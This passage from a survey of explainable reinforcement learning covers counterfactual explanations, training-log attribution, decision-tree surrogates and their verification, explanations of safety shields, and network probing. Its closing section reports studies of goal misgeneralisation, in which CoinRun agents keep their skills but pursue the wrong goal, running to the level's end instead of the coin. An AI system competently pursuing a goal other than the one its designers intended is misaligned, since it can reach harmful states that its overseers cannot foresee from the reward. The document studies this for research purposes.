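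When Huber and colleagues fed the generated images back to five agents, the agents took the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method. An image that fails this check is a false explanation, however realistic it looks, so a tool should check every image before showing it to anyone. The check is imperfect because the Pac-Man agents normally receive the last four frames, but the researchers repeated the generated frame four times, so the agents saw no movement.

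In one study, 81 participants had to say which object mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. They scored 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactual images, 1.18 with the older method's images and 1.65 with the new ones. They were no better at choosing the right agent for a task, and no more satisfied.

A realistic image, like a blurred patch, can leave the engineer unable to tell whether the pedestrian or the stripes made the car brake. If pedestrians and stripes always appear together in the recordings, the network will tend to erase both.

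### Situations that the agent can reach

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes counterfactuals as advice on what to change to get a different output. Such advice is useless if nobody can reach the new situation. For example, if a pedestrian is 6 m ahead of a car, a counterfactual that puts the pedestrian 9 m ahead differs by only 3 m, but the car cannot add that distance by driving forwards. If the new situation takes time to reach, something else may also have changed by then.

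Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to one where the agent would choose the desired action. They score each sequence on three costs:

- **Reachability** is the number of actions in the sequence.
- **Fidelity** is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would take all those actions. (This differs from the fidelity of a surrogate.)
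- **Stochastic certainty** is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the desired action at the end, estimated from repeated simulations.

The algorithm scales the first cost to between 0 and 1, adds the three with adjustable weights and searches a tree of possible futures for the lowest total. Suppose the passenger wants to know when the car would keep its speed, and the longest sequence allowed is 20 steps. One option is to brake for four steps until the pedestrian has crossed. If the policy brakes with probability 0.95 at each step, and the road is clear afterwards in 90% of simulations, the costs are 0.2, 0.19 and 0.1, which add up to 0.49. Swerving around the pedestrian takes only two steps, but the policy would do so with probability 0.04 and the manoeuvre works in 70% of simulations. Its costs are 0.1, 0.96 and 0.3, which add up to 1.36. Braking has the lower total, so the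 explanation would be that the car will drive on once the pedestrian has crossed.

In two small gridworlds with random events, RACCER's situations always led to the desired action, compared with 58% and 46% for GANterfactual-RL. RACCER's perfect score is guaranteed because it discards every situation that fails. A more informative result is that the states GANterfactual-RL generated were almost never reachable within 20 actions. RACCER found no answer in 20% to 25% of cases, mostly for actions that a well-trained agent would never take.

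In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted 76% of the agents' actions, compared with 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The two groups did about equally well (53% and 59%) at choosing the agent that suited a stated preference. Nobody did the tasks without explanations, so the study cannot show how much either method helped.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a larger problem, a simulated bike-sharing scheme whose agent moves bikes between five stations. Two of the methods are new variants of RACCER. "Advance", which would suit an operator, looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision. "Rewind" looks for different actions in the past, as an accident investigator would want to do.

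| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible situations | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training first. The implausible situations it generated broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The other methods avoid this because they only visit states that the simulator can produce, but they take too long for an operator who has a few seconds to decide. The agent observes 38 features, and even RACCER's answers changed about 12 of them on average, so someone would still have to work out which changes mattered. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

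Requiring that a situation be reachable makes the advice more useful but can make it harder to find what caused a decision. The car can't remove the stripes from a road, so a search limited to reachable situations would never show that the stripes alone make it brake.

### How far the action stays the same

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) deliberately includes situations that the agent could never reach. The user describes a situation as a list of factors. The distance between two situations is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus 1 for each categorical factor that differs. The search checks every situation one unit away, then two units away and so on, continuing only from those where the agent's action hasn't changed. It returns the connected set of situations with the same action, called the robustness region, and the nearest situations with a different action.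 The search queries the policy itself in each situation, so it doesn't rely on a surrogate that could be wrong.

Suppose the engineer lists two factors for the crossing, the pedestrian's distance in whole metres and whether the road has stripes. For a car that responds to people, the region covers distances up to 8 m, with or without stripes, and the nearest change is a pedestrian at 9 m. For a car that responds to stripes, the region covers every distance on a striped road, and the nearest change is a road without stripes. If the engineer had left stripes off the list, no pedestrian distance would have changed this second car's action, which would be a warning.

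Elashkin and Grumberg studied an agent that drives a taxi around a grid. When a fully trained agent picked up the passenger next to it, the region contained only three situations, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. When the same agent drove south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 situations. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way from the same place, and any change to the situation altered its action. A large region is desirable when the agent is driving across the grid but not when it is picking someone up, so size alone is a poor guide to safety.

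The exact search needs a state made up of separate factors, and it takes longer for larger regions. If the state were a camera image, each pixel would be a factor, and the answers would be hard to interpret.

### World models run backwards

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network, a reverse world model. The user names the action they wanted, and the world model predicts the state that action would have led to. From this prediction, the reverse model generates an image of the state that should have come before, which the user compares with the actual state.

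They tested the images on 70 people, using an agent that makes coffee in a game world. In four scenarios, somebody had moved, removed or blocked an object, and participants had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it. The chance of guessing both correctly was one in 16. Participants who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and snapshots. Participants found it hardest to identify the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% got right with the images and 3% without them.

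These are large improvements, but the experiment favoured the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so the generated images show that world, and the participants' task was close to spotting the difference between two pictures. If an agent had trained in many different kitchens, there would be no single world to show. The reverse model's training also doesn't require that the policy choose the user's action in the generated state. Participants who saw the images reported more trust, even though the agent had failed in every scenario they watched.

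### Replaying the training log

A passenger may also want to know which training experiences led the car to brake. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) test this by removing experiences from an agent's training and checking whether its decision changes. The agent drives in the CARLA driving simulator. It describes each situation with seven features, such as its speed and the gap to an object, and keeps a table of values for nine combinations of steering and pedals. The full task is a 232 m loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

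The method records every training update. It labels an update a bad experience if it involved a safety event, such as a collision, leaving the road, touching the lane edge or failing to yield. The researchers then replay the log from the same initial table in three ways. FULL keeps every update, SKIP leaves out the bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties.

A small example shows how the three can differ. Suppose the car has kept its speed near a pedestrian twice. The first time went well and set the value of keeping speed to 8. The second ended in a collision with a penalty of 20, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value fell to 8 + 0.5(−20 − 8) = −6. If braking is worth 5, the car brakes. Without the second update, keeping speed would still be worth 8, so the car would keep its speed. If we removed only the penalty, the collision would still end the episode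 and prevent any further reward, so the value would fall to 8 + 0.5(0 − 8) = 4. That is just below the value of braking, so the car would still brake.

Replay gives an exact answer for a table because each update changes a single entry, and the new value can be calculated from the logged step and the table at that moment. Removing an update also affects later updates that relied on the entry it changed, and replay recalculates those too. Replaying the whole log reproduces the trained table exactly.

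The results for whole drives, from 40 starting positions in each stage of training, were as follows.

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the car reached its goal from 33 of the 40 positions when trained with its bad experiences and from none when trained without them. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties from these experiences hurt performance more than removing the experiences entirely. An update without its penalty can still make a dangerous action look attractive, because the car earns reward for progress until the mistake. In the other three stages, the bad experiences made almost no difference.

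The collapse on the full task may be partly due to how many updates were removed, rather than which ones. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates replayed for that stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison.

### Which experiences lie behind one decision

To explain a single decision, Irfan and colleagues looked at drives where FULL succeeded and one of the other policies failed. From the failing policy's last two seconds, they took the last decision where FULL would have acted differently. They treated FULL's action as the fact and the failing policy's action as the foil. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences they could remove or neutralise to change FULL's choice.

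They found such a group for all 47 decisions they examined, and in 46 cases FULL switched to the foil. The median group contained one experience. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed the choice, which is unsurprising for a table, where distant entries rarely affect each other. In a tougher comparison, they removed ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state. The choice changed in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so bad experiences are not always the only reason for a decision.

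In the example that the paper follows throughout, the car approaches a junction and chooses to steer left and brake rather than go straight and accelerate. The explanation points to training episode 435, when going straight and accelerating in the same state took the car off the road and lowered that action's value from 41.65 to 32.53. The margin between the two actions changes as follows:

| Replay | Value of "left and brake" minus "straight and accelerate" |
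|---|---|
| All experiences | 6.14 |
| Penalty for leaving the road removed | 0.48 |
| Whole experience removed | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the total difference of 7.63, and most of the rest comes from the episode ending there. Removing the penalty alone would not have changed the decision. A developer can look up the episode and check whether the lesson was sensible.

Irfan and colleagues also tested whether these decisions affect the outcome of a drive. They let the failing policy drive up to the decision and then handed control to FULL, which reached the goal in 3 of 9 drives. In the other six, the handover came one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover. Once they had removed the relevant experiences, FULL did not reach the goal in any drive.

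Several of the paper's limitations affect how far to trust such an explanation. On the full task, the two best actions typically differed by only 0.009, so a tiny edit can change many decisions. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the software broke by the order of its list of actions. FULL passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 drives from which the decisions came. The replay shows what the car would have learned from the same log without episode 435's mistake, but if the car had never made that mistake, it would have explored differently afterwards and produced a different log.

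### Training data and neural networks

In a neural network, each update changes weights that all situations share, so it affects every later update. Finding out exactly how past experiences affected a decision requires a new training run for every group of experiences that might matter. According to Irfan and colleagues, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) limit the number of runs by sorting an agent's recorded trajectories into clusters and retraining the agent without each cluster in turn. If the agent stops braking when one cluster is missing, they attribute the braking to that cluster. The method works for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, but it identifies a type of experience rather than a single event.

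Gradient methods avoid retraining. Hu and colleagues (2025) compare the direction in which a recorded experience pushed the network's weights with the direction that would make the action being explained more likely. The closer the two directions, the more credit the experience gets. The comparison holds only for small changes around the current weights, and it treats each experience as a whole, so it cannot separate a crash from its penalty. Irfan and colleagues suggest checking such estimates against their exact results for tabular agents.

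Attribution could also help developers repair an agent. Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) estimate how each experience influences an agent and remove those that make it worse. Removal needs care because an experience with a bad reward can still have a good influence. On the full driving task, the car never reached its goal without its bad-reward experiences, most of which were minor hazards such as touching the lane edge.

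### Several true answers

The car at the crossing would have kept its speed if the pedestrian had been 9 m away or absent. It might also have done so if it had never had a certain accident in training, or if its designers had set a lower collision penalty. These explanations can all be true at once, and somebody has to decide what counts as near before the formula for the nearest situation can be used to choose one.

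That decision can be as arbitrary as a choice of units. Suppose another car's braking depends on both its speed and its distance from a pedestrian. It brakes for a pedestrian 6 m ahead, but would have driven on if the pedestrian had been 3 m further away or if the car had been going 5 km/h slower. If one metre counts the same as one kilometre per hour, the smallest change is to the pedestrian's position, because 3 is less than 5. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, the 5 becomes 1.4, and the smallest change is to the car's speed. People use counterfactuals to assign blame, and a manufacturer could draw attention to either the pedestrian or the car without saying anything false.

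The best answer depends on what the listener can do with it. A safety driver needs a change they can make in the next few seconds. An investigator needs one that the company could have made before the accident, and a developer needs one that distinguishes between two theories of what the network has learned, even if it involves a road that doesn't exist. No distance formula contains information about what the listener can do, so somebody has to supply it. An explanation should therefore state who chose the foil, the factors and the measure of distance.

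Sometimes it is better to explain the whole policy than to choose a contrast. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred a complete explanation of a policy to a contrastive one, and the complete version never did worse, at least when it was reasonably short. For example, "The car brakes for any pedestrian closer than 9 m" is no longer than most contrasts, and it also lets the passenger predict what the car will do next time.

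## Policies and safety rules that people can read

Anyone can read the rule "brake for any pedestrian closer than 9 m", but what it explains depends on its role in the car. If software applies the rule directly, with no neural network choosing the action, the rule is a faithful explanation because it causes the braking. If the rule is a surrogate, meaning an approximation of the network that drives the car, it may give the wrong reason. The rule can also restrict a network, as when a shield stops the car from keeping its speed near a pedestrian. The rule then explains why the car did not keep its speed, but not why the network braked rather than swerved.

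Among the works that Saulières reviews, 54 train a readable policy directly and 34 build a readable surrogate for a neural network. Engineers can also remove the network and let the surrogate drive the car. The surrogate's rules then explain the car's actions exactly, although they only approximate what the network would have done.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to their use. One response is to replace the network with something that a computer can check more easily. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that behave like a network in a car-racing simulator. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement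 Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which extracts a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests in which every branch ends in an action. The end of a branch is called a leaf. VIPER works as follows:

1. Let the network drive for several episodes and record every state together with the network's action.
2. Draw a training sample from the recordings in which states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
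3. Train a tree on the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the test that best separates the actions.
4. Let the tree drive, and add every state it reaches to the recordings, together with the action that the network would have taken there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the tree that performs best in validation.

Step 4 corrects a weakness of plain imitation. If the tree brakes slightly late, the car may end up 4 m from a pedestrian at full speed. The network never got into that situation, so its own drives don't show what to do. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained only on the network's own drives did worse than policies trained with this correction, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

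The weight of a state in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

For a network that always takes the best action, this equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, so the crossing is twice as likely to enter the sample as the open road. If a network provides only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as action values.

The weights also have the same blind spot as HIGHLIGHTS. For the car that responds to white stripes, they give very little importance to an unmarked street with a pedestrian. If the engineers let the tree test the pedestrian's distance but not the road markings, the tree would learn to brake for every close pedestrian, because the marked crossings outweigh the few unmarked streets where the network did not brake. The tree would then be wrong as an explanation of the network, although it would drive more safely if it replaced the network.

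Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, an older algorithm that corrects the data but does not weight it. On the game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves) for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that smaller trees can perform as well as VIPER's.

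### What the proofs cover

A decision tree divides all possible states into regions and takes one action in each, which makes it much easier to analyse than a neural network. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy version of Pong in which a paddle must keep a ball from leaving the bottom of the screen. Because the ball moves in straight lines, they could write "the ball gets past the paddle" as a set of linear inequalities. They then used a program called Z3 to search for a starting position that satisfies the inequalities, because if none exists, the tree never loses.

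Z3 found that the 31-node tree could lose, even though it had played perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found the region where the tree took a bad action, added one test at the top of the tree to override it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, though it may make others that nobody has found. A flaw or a safety proof found for a surrogate therefore may not carry over to the original network.

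Bastani and colleagues also proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, but the proof covers only ten time steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics. To test how much the short time span matters, König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used VIPER to extract 21 new trees for a similar cart-pole task and tried to verify each for 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 they found specific starting positions that led to failure. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault.

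Their verifier follows sets of states instead of single episodes. Suppose a pedestrian may be anywhere from 8 to 10 m ahead, and the tree brakes below 9 m. The verifier splits this range at 9 m, calculates which states can follow from braking in the nearer part and from keeping speed in the farther part, and repeats this at every step. Because it rounds the sets outwards, a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but the verifier may also raise false alarms.

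König and colleagues also use the failures to repair trees. They trace each failure back to earlier states and start half of the further training episodes from those states. In a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably succeeds within 200 steps from every starting position. Further training without the failures achieved this in 46 runs. "Safe" in this task means reaching the hilltop in time rather than avoiding harm. On cart-pole, the average number of steps verified as safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verifier ran out of memory before it could prove any tree safe for all 200 steps.

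### What trees and programs achieve in 2025 and 2026

A decision tree can often match a neural network on simple tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate networks and found that the trees could lose about half of the reward on harder tasks.

| Task | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
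| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 233 | 149 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walking robot | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The tree's better result in Lunar Lander may mean that the network had overfitted, that is, learned details of its training that don't help elsewhere.

Ringer and Tokic then shortened the trees by removing the branches that the agent visited least, as long as the average reward stayed above a limit. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. This pruning is risky because the branches that handle emergencies are rarely visited. Suppose a car earns 1,000 points per drive, and removing its branch for pedestrians causes one collision per 100 drives, with a penalty of 500 points. The average falls by only 5 points, or 0.5%, so a limit that tolerates a 1% loss would allow this removal.

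A surrogate can also match a policy's actions closely on recorded data and still control the system poorly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched a network's actions on recorded cart-pole states. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, whereas the network had pushed smoothly.

When a tree is trained directly, the policy that engineers optimise is the same one that people read. SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), adjusts a tree's tests and actions with the reward-based updates that normally train a network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an average of 50.5 nodes after pruning. The main rule in its tree for the car in the valley is to accelerate in the direction the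 car is already moving.

No type of readable policy is best for every task. Kohler and colleagues extracted about 40,000 small policies from trained networks. A tree best balanced reward and simplicity in Pong, but a small neural network did so in Lunar Lander. None of the policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers compared with 20 for Pong.

Language models can now write policies as ordinary code. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a Python program and revises it based on how it played. For Pong, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle respond to smaller errors, and the score rose from −8 to +18. In three of six Atari games, the programs beat networks trained for 20 million steps with PPO, a standard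 reinforcement-learning algorithm. The programs used fewer than 60,000 steps in most games.

Revisions can also make a program worse. In 72% of the Atari episodes, the program scored below the best one found so far in the same run, so Ahmed and colleagues keep the best version. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes the same problem in rule-based policies maintained by a coding agent, where a new rule can fix one failure but cause another in a scenario the policy used to handle. Ahmed and colleagues' programs for simulated robots are less readable. The language model writes a list of meaningful quantities, such as a joint's speed, but a search algorithm then fits a table of weights that turns them into forces. A reader can see what the controller measures but would struggle to work out why it moves a leg.

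### Explaining a shield

A shield can provide a readable safety rule while a capable network still chooses the actions. But most shields are large lookup tables that list the permitted actions for every state, and these are about as hard to understand as a network. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a table into a set of small decision trees.

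They start from a world model, which gives the probability of each next state, and a written safety specification, such as "never collide". The risk of a state is the lowest probability of violating the specification within the next h steps that any policy could achieve:

risk(s, h) = min over all policies of P(violation within h steps, starting from s)

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, with one step fewer to go:

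risk(s, a, h) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Suppose keeping speed has a 0.9 probability of leading to a state with a 1% risk and a 0.1 probability of leading to a state with a 50% risk. The action's risk is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%. The user sets a threshold ε, which would rule this action out at 5% but permit it at 10%.

Each of these risks is the chance of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on, whereas the learned critics in xSRL estimate what will happen under the agent's own policy. An agent that took ten actions in a row with a 5% risk each, when a safe alternative was available every time, would therefore have about a 40% chance of at least one violation, even though the shield had permitted every action.

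Rieder and colleagues sort states into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | All actions |
| Critical | Some actions are within it and some exceed it | Only those within it |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds it, but no violation has happened yet | Only the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The violation has happened | None |

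The explanation has three levels. A risk tree, built in advance, shows which class the current state belongs to and why. An action tree shows which actions the shield permits in that class. A consequence tree shows how a blocked action could lead to a violation.

In their worked example, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, so they are 4 m apart. An operator asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The risk tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The action tree shows that only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 m. Beyond 5 m, keeping speed would also be safe. The consequence tree shows that keeping speed would take the car to position 5, from which it would hit the object within two steps even if it braked.

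To build the consequence tree, the algorithm assumes that the agent takes the blocked action once and then the safest action at every later step. It collects the most probable paths to a violation until their combined probability exceeds the threshold, then merges paths that begin the same way. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, and the threshold was 7.5%. The tree for one blocked move contained paths with a combined probability of 8%, enough to justify blocking it.

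Unlike a surrogate, the risk tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does. The trees are also much smaller than the lookup tables. In the highway tests, the shield enforced a distance of 20 m from other vehicles and allowed no risk (ε = 0).

| Setting | Size of lookup table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in risk tree | Nodes in action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
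| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing (two versions) | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels helps a lot in the two settings with variable speed and very little with fixed speed. Some trees are much larger than average, such as one action tree with 81 nodes in the two-lane setting with variable speed. For three lanes with variable speed, the paper's appendix gives different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for the risk tree and an average of 36 for the action trees. Rieder and colleagues judged how understandable the trees are by their size and did not test them on users.

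### What the shield's explanation leaves out

The shield and its explanation depend on the same world model. In the three-lane setting with variable speed, the agent crashed a few times during training despite the shield, because the model was not fully accurate. If a model underestimates a danger, the trees may present a dangerous action as safe. The specification can also be incomplete. For example, a rule about keeping 20 m from other vehicles does not protect pedestrians.

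Keeping a tree small also requires well-chosen tests. Rieder and colleagues supplied quantities for these tests, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated now. They note that another such quantity would have drastically shrunk the largest risk tree, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task.

Even with a perfect model and specification, the trees do not explain why the network acts as it does on an open road, where the shield permits every action. At the crossing, the shield might permit only braking, and the explanation would be the same for the car that responds to people and the one that responds to stripes. On an unmarked street, the shield would make the second car brake. The explanation would be correct but would omit that the network would otherwise have driven on. Engineers could find this out by logging the action the network would have chosen without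 the shield.

### The case for using only readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *SPOT* (2025) applies this argument to reinforcement learning, since explanations added to a neural policy afterwards can be incomplete or misleading. If the policy of the car that responds to stripes were a small decision tree, one of its tests would be for white stripes, and an engineer could find that test by reading the tree.

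This advantage shrinks as trees grow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always list the tests behind a VIPER tree's action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Kohler and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. Some researchers therefore limit size from the start, as in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which caps its programs at a depth of 4. Restricting programs can reduce performance. For example, *DiPRL* (2026), whose programs contain only if-else rules, may learn a readable but inferior program when a task needs loops.

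How much a decision tree's size matters depends on the reader. An accident investigator only has to follow the branch that the agent took, which is ten tests long in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves. An inspector who has to approve the whole policy needs to know about all 1,024 leaves. If the tree is too large to read, a verifier can help the inspector, but only with properties that someone has specified. Even for a three-node tree, explaining why the agent brakes at 9 m rather than 12 m requires an account of the expected consequences or of the training.

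A more serious objection is that people can understand a tree only if they understand its inputs. VIPER's tree for Pong received the positions of the ball and paddle, and Ahmed and colleagues used software that turns each Atari frame into a list of objects. In Farooq and Iqbal's study of drone teams, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), some inputs had no obvious meaning. The drones' networks exchanged up to 128 message codes whose use they had developed in training, and the surrogate trees tested for these codes. A reader could see that a drone turned because it received a certain code, but not what the code meant. The trees were also large, with about 1,800 to 4,200 tests per drone. They matched the networks' actions 97.9% of the time, and a formal analysis based on them put the probability of a collision at 0.3%, below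 the limit of 1%. In simulation, the networks' results were within 0.6 percentage points of the verified ones, which is good evidence but not a proof about the networks.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for tasks like cart-pole, where the inputs are a few physical measurements and a tiny decision tree does as well as a neural network. A car with cameras usually needs a network even to estimate how far away a pedestrian is. If that network had learned to report a pedestrian wherever it detects stripes, people could read the car's actual rule, "brake for any pedestrian closer than 9 m", without discovering the fault. Engineers would have to test the network separately, with pedestrians on unmarked streets and with empty striped crossings.

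## Looking inside the agent's network

Engineers can test a car on different streets to find a fault such as reliance on white stripes. They can also look for the fault in the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the network turns a camera image into an action. Activations can show what the network has computed from the pixels, while a saliency map shows which pixels affect the output.

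### Reading a concept, then changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a pedestrian is present, from a network's activations. Engineers record the activations in many situations, label each situation and train the probe on the result. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer k:

lₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of learned weights for answer k. The probe scores each answer by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score.

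An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose one layer of the car's network has two activations. The first is 1 if there are stripes, the second is 1 if there is a person, and the score for braking is three times the first. A probe can detect people perfectly from the second activation, even though that activation has no effect on braking. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes decoding as evidence of association, and experiments that change activations as evidence about interventions.

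To find out whether the agent uses the information, engineers add the probe's weights to the activations and let the rest of the network run:

g′ = g + wₖ

In the example, this raises the second activation but doesn't change the score for braking, so the engineers learn that the car doesn't brake for people.

This test can also mislead. If people and stripes always appear together in the recordings, the two activations are always equal, and the probe will probably give them equal weight. Adding the probe's weights then raises the stripes activation too, so the car brakes and the engineers wrongly conclude that it brakes for people. To avoid this, they need recordings of empty crossings and of people on unmarked streets.

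### What a CoinRun agent detects

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a randomly generated level, avoids buzzsaws and enemies, and collects a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

Instead of choosing concepts in advance, they calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value estimate. The method, integrated gradients, raises all the activations a together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect along the way:

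contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

F is the part of the network between this layer and the value estimate, and α runs from 0 to 1. A second algorithm groups the contributions into a few features, which the researchers named by looking at the image patches where each was strongest. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others.

The features helped explain the agent's mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200, in one case because an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account. In another case, the value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network misclassified the crouching player as a buzzsaw. The estimate also rose from 95% to 98% when the network misclassified a curved shape in the background as a coin. Neither misclassification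 lasted long enough to affect the agent's actions.

Hilton and colleagues then tested the features by editing the network so that later layers no longer received a chosen one. If v is the feature's direction, the edit replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) v

They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent collided with when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
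|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses these features to avoid the corresponding hazards. But when buzzsaws were invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them, far more than the edited network did. Further editing made the network only about 50% blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities, so it must have other ways to detect them. After a crash, an investigator who found the buzzsaw feature inactive could not conclude that the network had missed the buzzsaw.

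The features were also much harder to interpret when the agent had trained on fewer levels. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call them illustrative. The agents trained on 100 levels finished 62% to 64% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the agents most likely to fail in new situations will be the hardest to inspect.

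### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can detect coins without pursuing them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

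Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct, so nobody could have found the fault by reading it. The explanation "The agent jumped over the buzzsaw to reach the coin" would have fit the agent's behaviour in the training levels but given the wrong reason for it. They argue that such an agent may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

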